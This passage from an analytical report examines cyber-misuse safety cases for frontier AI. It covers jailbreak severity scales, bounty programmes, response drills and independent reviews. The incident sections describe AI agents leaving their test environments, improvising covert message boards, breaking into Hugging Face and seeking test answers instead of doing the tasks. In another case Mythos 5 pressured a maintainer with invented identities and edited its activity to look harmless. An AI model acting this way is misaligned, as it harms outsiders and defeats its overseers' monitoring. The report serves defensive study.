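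If one scorer is a point stricter than another on each of the four axes, their totals differ by four points, which could put the same jailbreak in different levels. Anthropic published worked examples but no measurement of how often independent scorers agree. A simple test would be to have a developer, a government agency and an outside laboratory rate the same 30 jailbreak reports independently, then compare the ratings.

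Another drawback of adding the scores is that a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another. A well-known, easy and broad technique that offers a small gain could get a higher total than a secret, narrow one that gives experts a powerful new ability. Discretionary increases can correct this, but they bring back the personal judgement that a common scale is meant to reduce.

Measuring against rivals' models causes more disagreement. In July 2026 FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while breaking those of the other two models cost less than $300 each.

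Anthropic's draft counts weaker AI models among the existing tools, but does not specify whether a rival's model must be willing to help or whether an attacker may jailbreak it first. If easy jailbreaks count, a rival's weak safeguards can lower severity ratings, just as they can shift Anthropic's boundary for finding flaws. Scorers who make different assumptions could also rate the same evidence differently. A rating should therefore state whether the comparison models had working safeguards.

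### Lessons from rating software flaws

The draft resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that a CVSS score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. It cites research in which picking which flaws to repair by CVSS severity alone did no better than picking at random, and notes that the US government has replaced its CVSS-based repair rules.

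Similarly, none of the CJS scale's four axes records whether criminals are already using a jailbreak, although that might be a reason to raise the rating. A technique's rating also doesn't depend on where customers have deployed the model. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on an agent that can change a company's live systems than on a customer service chatbot.

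This second criticism matters more when an attacker takes control of an agent that another company has deployed than when a criminal uses the model to attack somebody else, because that criminal supplies the tools.

Competing scales may also conflict. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for flaws in AI systems, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 on a scale described in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. A quarter of the score depends on the share of tested vendors that the jailbreak affects. If a technique that worked on one of five vendors starts to work on all five, this part of the score rises from 0.5 to 2.5. On Anthropic's scale, the same change could lower the jailbreak's capability gain, because attackers could now get the same help from four other companies.

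Both approaches are reasonable. 0DIN's score measures how large the problem is for the whole industry, while Anthropic's capability gain measures what one more jailbroken model adds. A government deciding whether to warn the public may care more about 0DIN's score.

Anthropic is developing its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes.

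A shared scale would make ratings easier to compare, but Resilient Cyber doubts that people will trust one owned by the companies being rated. It would prefer an independent owner such as the security nonprofit OWASP, which is developing its own scoring system. The newsletter's author has a stake in the outcome as a founding member of that project, but the rated companies would still have a conflict of interest if they owned the scale.

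### Who receives the reports?

A developer can act on outsiders' findings only if they have a way to report them. Gleave writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, as well as the programme for cyber jailbreaks mentioned earlier. It promised to begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it had confirmed the severity. The strength of this promise may depend heavily on how quickly staff do so. If the company and the researcher argue about the rating for a week, the jailbreak may keep working throughout. A developer could avoid this by setting a deadline for the rating and acting on the reporter's rating if it misses the deadline.

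Bounties bring in findings that the developer's own red team missed. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes an earlier contest with 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams shared $55,000. One passed every level with a universal jailbreak, one used a nearly universal one, and two combined several narrower jailbreaks.

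Unlike most bounty results, those figures include participants who tried and failed. They show that one person can break a safeguard that hundreds of others failed to break. For a safety case, the single universal jailbreak matters more than the low proportion of winners, because the winner could have published it for everyone else to use.

A bounty can also test a developer's monitoring, which is one of the stated aims of Anthropic's standing programme. When a researcher submits a working jailbreak, staff can search their records to see whether monitoring had already flagged it. Suppose researchers submit 20 working jailbreaks and monitoring had already flagged 12. The company would not have noticed the other eight by itself, and each gives an estimate of how long a similar failure could have lasted.

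### Drills that measure the whole failure

A safety case can use drill results if the drills measure the right period. In this invented example, the drill begins when a tester starts using a new jailbreak against a test system without warning the response team.

| Hours since the jailbreak first worked | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The tester gets the first prohibited answer |
| 60 | Monitoring flags the activity |
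| 66 | Staff confirm the jailbreak and rate its severity |
| 70 | Staff suspend exploit help for the public |
| 190 | A repaired classifier passes its tests |
| 214 | Staff restore the feature after further checks |

Attackers could have used the jailbreak for 70 hours, and the developer was unaware of it for the first 60. A drill that began with the alert would have measured only the last ten hours. Halving the time until the alert would shorten the exposure by 30 hours, compared with five hours for halving the time staff need after it.

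In the drill, suspending the feature would have left customers without it for 144 hours, or six days. If the developer had instead waited for the repaired classifier, customers would have kept the feature, but attackers would have had at least 190 hours rather than 70.

The developer should report the slowest drill as well as the average. If nine drills take three days each and one takes 20, the average is 4.7 days, well under a limit of 12 days, even though one drill in ten exceeded it. Ten successes out of ten would still be only modest evidence, because by the same calculation as for planted campaigns, up to about a quarter of safeguard failures could exceed the limit. Some drills should take place at night or on a holiday, because attackers can choose when to start.

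Rollback, or returning to an earlier version of a model or filter, needs its own test. Staff should measure how long a rollback takes to reach every customer, including those who use the model through a cloud company, and check that the jailbreak fails on the earlier version. They should also ask important customers, such as hospitals, to switch to their backups for an hour, so that customers can fix any that don't work before an emergency.

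### Why a written plan is weak evidence

Suppose a developer promises in its plan that the head of the response team will suspend help with exploits within four hours of a confirmed jailbreak. A reviewer cannot tell from the plan whether that person has the technical permissions to do so, whether the change will reach every customer, or whether senior managers will overrule it.

Published plans have often lacked basic details. In December 2024 Tech Policy Press (2024) found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked clear, detailed and actionable plans for incidents after release. By July 2026 several companies had published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear statements of who makes decisions. The companies may have better private plans,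 but outsiders cannot give them credit for those.

A named decision-maker counts as evidence if the developer can show that this person, or a deputy, was available and had the power to act. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario of a model that secretly takes over computing power, staff identify the problem at five in the morning, while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The leader of the security team shuts the model down without waiting for them, because the plan allows it. A developer can test this in a drill by making the usual decision-maker unreachable.

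Thresholds are more convincing if the developer fixes them before an incident. In the same scenario, software suspends the model for most customers once users mark more than 3% of its answers as unsatisfactory. A cyber threshold might be two confirmed exploits from the same jailbreak in one day. Without a fixed threshold, managers would have to decide what counts as serious while losing money, and could keep asking for more evidence. An outsider can also compare a fixed threshold with the records to see whether the developer acted when it should have.

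No drill can fully reproduce the pressure of losing customers and revenue, because everyone involved knows that both will come back. It is more convincing if the company has withdrawn a profitable feature during a real incident because its own threshold required it to.

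## How well has incident response worked in practice?

Three incidents in the summer of 2026 tested incident response. In June, a reported jailbreak of the safeguards meant to stop customers from misusing Claude Fable 5 led the US government to restrict the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for almost three weeks. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, a Claude model that AISI was testing tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Nobody had asked the models to attack real organisations in either of the July incidents.

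### Fable 5: three days in use, 19 days withdrawn

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards. According to Anthropic, their method led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of the researchers' report and imposed export controls on both models on June 12.

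The controls required Anthropic to restrict access for foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company suspended both models for everyone.

Access returned in stages, starting on June 26, when the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a set of US organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government could approve its users by name.

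Containment was fast. A government order suspended Fable 5 after only three days of public use, so an attacker who knew the bypass had at most about three days to use it there. But this speed is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's own procedures work, because outside researchers found the bypass, the government forced the suspension, and Anthropic considered the problem minor. Without the order, the company might have kept the model available while it worked on a repair. The incident therefore provides no evidence that Anthropic would withdraw a profitable model because its own threshold required it to.

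### Did the response match the severity?

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest rating on the severity scale the company drafted afterwards.

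That comparison covers only what Amazon produced with the technique, which may be less than the technique could have produced. A flaw that every model can find is an easy one, and the same technique applied to code with a better hidden flaw might have drawn on the abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. Anthropic says the technique allowed only a borderline behaviour involving routine defensive work. A direct test would be to use the technique on flaws that weaker models miss and see whether Fable 5 reveals them. Anthropic's account includes no such result.

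The outside experts quoted earlier, including Katie Moussouris and the security leaders who signed the open letter, mostly sided with Anthropic. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the suspension of almost three weeks is harder to explain, because the government's own testers thought highly of even the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed.

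The government's reasons are less clear. Anthropic says only that the directive came after officials learned of Amazon's report, and Infosecurity Magazine mentions the government's safety and security concerns. There was still a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Within three days of the launch, officials had learned that somebody could get past the safeguards on a public version of the same model. They could not yet know whether the technique was narrow or universal, so a brief halt while testers found out would have been a sensible precaution.

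The length of the halt and the number of people it affected are harder to justify. Comparing a handful of flaws across several models should probably take days rather than weeks. The order also restricted people by nationality, although the problem was what the model could do. If Anthropic had suspended only security work on Fable 5, or sent those requests to a weaker model, most customers would have kept the service and the bypass would have been as useless as it was during the halt.

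The repair caused the extra wrongful blocks described earlier, but the new classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure applies only to that technique. If 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic replies that what gets through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

The benefit may be small, however, because Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. An attacker could get the same answer from this weaker model unless its own safeguards stop the request. If Anthropic is right about the severity, the classifier mainly served to end the suspension, and it still interrupts programmers.

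The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that it is still unclear how anyone will assess future jailbreaks. Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly of significant ones and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. These steps could shorten the next dispute, because officials would have test results sooner. They would not have helped Anthropic keep serving US citizens in June, because that required a way to check nationality. A developer can find such gaps by running a drill in which staff try to restrict a model by user, country and task.

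### Hugging Face: the warnings before the break-in

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had several chances to stop the failure before anyone outside the company was harmed. It was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which models try to build working exploits. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that apply to customers to measure the models' full abilities, and the agents were supposed to have no direct access to the internet. Some tasks were impossible. Many agents tried to obtain the answers instead of doing the tasks, and they inferred that Hugging Face might have those answers.

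Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that around 1,200 agents used a message board they had improvised from a service for downloading software, and that around 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

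| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 4–6 | The agents' activity causes an outage. Responders find that agents have administrator control of the software service, take it offline and repair the flaw. |
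| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume. |
| July 8 | Agents build a new message board by a different method and begin reaching the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 19 | An alert about agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation. |
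| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research prototype. |

Hugging Face's own staff and AI agents detected and stopped the intruding agents, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. By then, the intruders had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and copied four private code repositories. The blog post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) relays a finding that the intruders had reached the files they wanted and mostly stopped before they lost access. Containment therefore did more to limit possible further harm than to limit the theft.

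Safeguards on commercial AI models hindered Hugging Face's response to a breach by AI agents. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help reconstruct them, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that commercial providers' guardrails could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and rebuilt a timeline of about 17,600 events. It found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders. Organisations that might need such access in an emergency should apply in advance, since even a two-day review is long during an attack.

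### Why the early alerts did not help

OpenAI's tools raised alerts on June 27 and July 5, so the problem was mostly how people handled them. On June 27, responders already knew that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the message board existed or how much the communication between agents mattered.

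Staff then made an inadequate repair. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. It had closed one technical route, but the agents still had impossible tasks, looked for shortcuts and could exchange messages through the same service. They found another route one day after the evaluations resumed. Staff had relaxed containment before removing the threat, which is the mistake Gruetzemacher warned of.

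OpenAI also did not detect the attack on Hugging Face as it happened. On July 17, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The alert two days later concerned activity inside OpenAI that was not part of the attack. Investigators made the connection when they found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored elsewhere. Nine days had passed since the start of the break-in, 23 since the June alert and 55 since the sighting in May.

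Once staff understood what had happened, they moved quickly. In the first hours of July 20, they removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents used for messages. Shutting down the whole family of research models took longer. OpenAI reported them shut down by July 23, but then found one more version in light use and stopped it on July 29. A developer that plans to withdraw a model should therefore keep an up-to-date list of every copy and variant.

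The later changes disrupted OpenAI's work enough to suggest that it took the incident seriously. OpenAI said on September 1 that it had paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

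The new escalation rule most directly addresses the mistake made in June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI now monitors models' reasoning and actions during training and evaluation, having previously concentrated on coding work inside the company. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on software that ends an evaluation if the people it pages do not answer.

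These are still mostly descriptions of what staff should do. Records of drills, or of evaluations that staff paused, would be better evidence that they do it.

### What can a retrospective test show?

OpenAI believes that the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the incident. It based this on several tests that it ran afterwards:

- Its production classifiers would have flagged high-risk answers in the evaluation as unsafe.
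- With the instructions and software that customers of its coding tool Codex use, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of the original level.
- A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each recorded run that OpenAI tested.

OpenAI also says that its new reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI deployed that monitor later, so the claim is evidence for the repair but not for the statement about earlier safeguards.

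Replaying an incident can expose a plainly inadequate detector. If the reviewing model had missed most of these actions, no one should rely on it to catch similar ones. Passing the replay is weaker evidence that a detector works, for reasons the incident illustrates.

Tests on recorded agents cannot show how agents would react to being blocked, and the real agents replaced their message board within days of losing it. Somebody also has to act on a flag, and in June people received an alert but let the run continue. The tests also don't show how often the same detectors would interrupt harmless evaluations, and staff who get 30 false alerts a night will soon assume the next one is false too.

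ExploitGym requires agents to write exploits, which OpenAI's public safeguards block by default, so the classifiers would have interfered with the evaluation even if every agent had behaved perfectly. They would have prevented the break-in by blocking the test itself. The default blocking is reassuring about public use, but a developer that wants to measure its model's full ability to write exploits has to switch those classifiers off and needs other protection in their place.

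Cutting attempts to 1% of their earlier number may also lower the risk by less than it seems when agents share what they learn. In a hypothetical case, 500 of 1,000 agents try to get out of the test environment, and a cut to 1% leaves five. If one of the five succeeds and tells the others how, the chance of an incident has fallen by far less than a hundredfold.

Test results for the next model, GPT-6 Astra, depended heavily on the scenario. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets nearby. In the tests that imitated the original setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went after the targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that in AISI's simulations, also with the classifiers off, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6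 Sol and GPT-5.5.

Both results can be right, because OpenAI's test gave the model a chance to compromise the security systems around its task, while AISI's gave it a chance to attack outsiders through software they use. Astra may have learned not to compromise those security systems without learning a general rule about staying within its task. A developer should therefore test a repair on situations that differ from the incident that prompted it, ideally ones someone else designed.

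Outsiders have had only limited means to check OpenAI's account. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report marks. Jackson and Ford object that the investigators could not use the research prototype, had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse much of the data, and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. That period leaves out the sighting in May and everything OpenAI did from July 19 on. The public has only OpenAI's word for how it missed the first warning and how well it eventually responded. thezvi complains that OpenAI's report contains little about the company's decisions and safety culture, which is where the June and July mistakes seem to lie.

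### AISI: three days to notice, one hour to contain

AISI's incident began on July 25, while OpenAI was still shutting down its prototype. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs by seven models in a comparison of two cyber ranges. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. In another case, a member of the public was suspicious of a file and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this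 depended on people being alert.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. Measured from the alert, as in a drill, the response was excellent. But it came about three days after the first unsanctioned action, and nearly all of that time passed before anyone knew, so responding faster to the alert would have saved at most an hour.

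The alert came from general monitoring of AISI's network, because nothing was monitoring the evaluation itself. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible to complete within its limits, but agents misbehaved in some correctly set up runs too.

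AISI says that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had asked for a jump in capability to trigger this kind of reassessment. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, and it is adding checks that each task is solvable and monitoring that can block actions during a run. It notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and other affected parties. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

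Such searches can miss incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards, accessed real computer systems after a misconfiguration connected a test to the internet. Anthropic announced them on July 30 after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, which the company found only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. The first scan had left out the set of records that contained it.

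Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the first scan, mainly because the search covered more records. But finding four known incidents does not show how many unknown ones the method would miss. Investigators could measure that by planting cases, as with the test campaigns described earlier.

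### Why did the model go beyond its task?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. This rate of about one in five is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere, because the nine runs were not independent. AISI reports that one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused.

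It also matters whether the model thought the people were real. When AISI first announced the incident, it could not say. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation to find out more. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

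This weakens the argument that the model was merely confused about being in a test. It also creates a problem for monitors that read a model's reasoning, which OpenAI has made central to its new controls. If the reasoning describes a real target as simulated, a monitor that relies on that description may let the attack through. A safer monitor would check the action against a list of systems that the task allows, regardless of the model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

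AISI (2026) concludes, in a summary of this work, that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Misuse and unauthorised action need separate arguments

The July incidents show that a safety case about customer misuse leaves out part of the risk from the same capabilities. They don't show that safeguards against customer misuse fail, because no criminal was involved, the relevant classifiers were off, and most of the agents at OpenAI ran on a model that was never available to the public. OpenAI now names two ways that a model like Astra could cause severe cyber harm: malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorised actions itself. These risks differ in ways that affect almost every part of a safety case.

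| | Misuse by a customer | Unauthorised action by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harmful aim | A person asks for help with an attack | The model attacks in pursuit of a task that may be legitimate |
| Period of risk | From release onwards | From training onwards, including tests before release |
| What a monitor should look for | Prohibited requests and answers | Actions outside the limits of the task |
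| First containment step | Restrict the account or feature | Stop the run and cut its connections |
| Main evidence before release | Red teams that try to get past safeguards | Tests of the model's conduct, and attempts to break out of the test environment |

Even a perfect classifier for prohibited requests can miss the second kind of harm, because the request may be innocent. Better vetting of users would not help either, since AISI was about as trustworthy a user as a developer could find.

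Both risks arise with customers who have exemptions. Suppose an approved security firm asks an agent to test a client's network. The request is legitimate, and the developer has relaxed its cyber safeguards for the firm. If the agent cannot find a way in, it might attack one of the client's suppliers, which never agreed to a test. A safety case that covers only dishonest customers would not address this. The developer would need evidence that the agent stays within the client's systems, or that controls outside the agent keep it there.

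A safety case should also state who may run the model with its safeguards off, under what conditions, and who monitors its use. These settings, which include the developer's own tests and those of outside evaluators, may have few users, but they combine the model's full abilities with the fewest restrictions. OpenAI has promised to recommend security controls to outside testers who run higher-risk evaluations. Testers can decline a recommendation, so a developer whose safety case relies on those controls would have to make them a condition of access and check that testers have put them in place.

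## Who outside the company checks these measures, and what must it report?

Most public evidence about monitoring and incident response comes from the companies that do this work, and outsiders have few ways to check it.

A benchmark score is easier for outsiders to check than a claim about monitoring. If a developer reports that its model solved 80% of a public set of tasks, another laboratory with access to the model can run the same tasks. To check a claim that monitoring catches 90% of attack campaigns, the laboratory would need the developer's records, which contain customers' private conversations. It would also need the thresholds at which the monitors raise an alert, and the developer has good reason to keep those secret, since an attacker who knew them could stay just below them.

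The safeguards also keep changing. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer retrains its classifiers every day, whereas the outside review of DeepMind's scheming case took three months. If a review of those classifiers took as long, it would describe a version that the developer had since replaced about 90 times.

Outsiders such as bounty hunters can attack the public product, but they can test safeguards only on the traffic they can reach. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that, for 11 months, the classifiers meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. A red team using an ordinary account could have tested those classifiers every week without noticing the gap. The same could happen with cyber classifiers, so a reviewer needs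 a list of every route to the model and evidence that the safeguards run on each.

Access is of limited use to outsiders if the company has made no precise claim for them to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature, because companies rarely make structured, standardised claims that evidence could confirm or refute. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled methods of measurement. Cyber safeguards are easier to measure. For example, an outsider could compare a claim that staff notice a universal jailbreak within eight days with records of drills and past incidents.

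Outsiders could also run the planted campaigns described earlier. An evaluator that opened ordinary accounts and staged attacks on its own test systems could estimate the miss rate without reading customers' conversations or learning any threshold. Senior managers would have to approve the exercise in advance, keep it secret from the staff who review alerts, and let the evaluator publish a bad result.

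### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments about risk. The review most relevant to monitoring, published in October 2026, examined Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to July 15. In that report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.

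Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, asked whether that rating was justified. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

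This judgement was about misalignment and does not measure how well Anthropic detects customers who want help with cyberattacks. The report's appendix on monitoring describes how Anthropic monitors its own internal use of the models. Its three main threat models are misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, so they do not include cyber misuse by customers.

Two of the findings still matter for a cyber safety case. Readers of the public version had too favourable a picture of the monitoring, and only someone with the internal version could tell. A company's published account of its customer monitoring could also make that monitoring look better than it is, without readers being able to tell.

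The other finding is METR's reason for agreeing, which amounts to an inability argument, meaning that the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited. Such an argument can hold even when monitoring is weak, but the leading models are now too capable for it to apply to cyber misuse. If a developer's monitoring of cyber requests turned out to be weaker than it looked, limited capability would no longer keep the risk low.

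METR received much more access for its next reviews, published in November. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

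METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the group could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that its readers did not share its extra access because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, which lets readers judge how much they are taking on trust.

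A review of cyber safeguards would face the same conflict, and the case for secrecy would be stronger because publishing exactly how an attacker evaded detection would help other attackers. The reviewer could still publish numbers, such as how many staged campaigns the monitoring missed and the longest time it took to detect one.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. This gives some reassurance that a reviewer can depend on a company for access and still criticize it.

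In an earlier review in March, the outside group METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR said it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

That is a reasonable inference, but its strength depends on how well anyone was looking. The January test incident, which Anthropic found only in August, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. This does not contradict METR, which was referring to public use, but it shows that an incident can go unnoticed for seven months inside the company that has the records. Anthropic found the incident while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so the prospect of an outside review helped uncover it.

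### Government tests of safeguards

AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out the five-step plan described in an earlier section. A developer that follows it gives outside reviewers something to inspect at every step. Reviewers can compare the stated requirements with the instructions the classifier receives. They can check the list of safeguards against each route to the model, which would have exposed a gap like the one with the contractors. They can also repeat a sample of the tests and check whether the developer carried out its planned reassessments on time.

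The last step, judging whether the evidence is sufficient, is harder to hand over to an outside reviewer. A developer and a government may accept different levels of risk, and under a voluntary plan a reviewer who finds the evidence insufficient cannot stop a release.

In the United States, Anthropic is the public's only source for CAISI's verdict that Fable 5's old and new safeguards were both "extraordinarily strong". The company's announcement omits the number of testers, the hours they spent and their definition of a successful attack. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the verdict rests on an afternoon's work by three people or a month's work by thirty, which should carry much more weight in a safety case.

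By contrast, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on its own cyber ranges and published the results itself. It included the number of runs and the setup error that made the test easier, so readers can discount the result accordingly. A company that wants to cite a government test in its safety case should ask the government to publish a summary, even if the details have to stay secret.

Anthropic has promised the US government more access in future. It will give selected agencies early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and will assign technical staff to work with the testers. It will also show the government its threat reports before publication. Agencies could therefore examine safeguards before a model's release, and they could continue to do so afterward because Anthropic has offered to share each new safeguard after a significant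 jailbreak. Anthropic hopes to develop a voluntary common standard with government and industry, though it also wants strong regulation to turn such rules into law.

### How do companies' published frameworks score?

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy that describes how they identify serious risks and what they will do about them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

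Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies lost many of their points by lacking measures that at least one competitor had already adopted.

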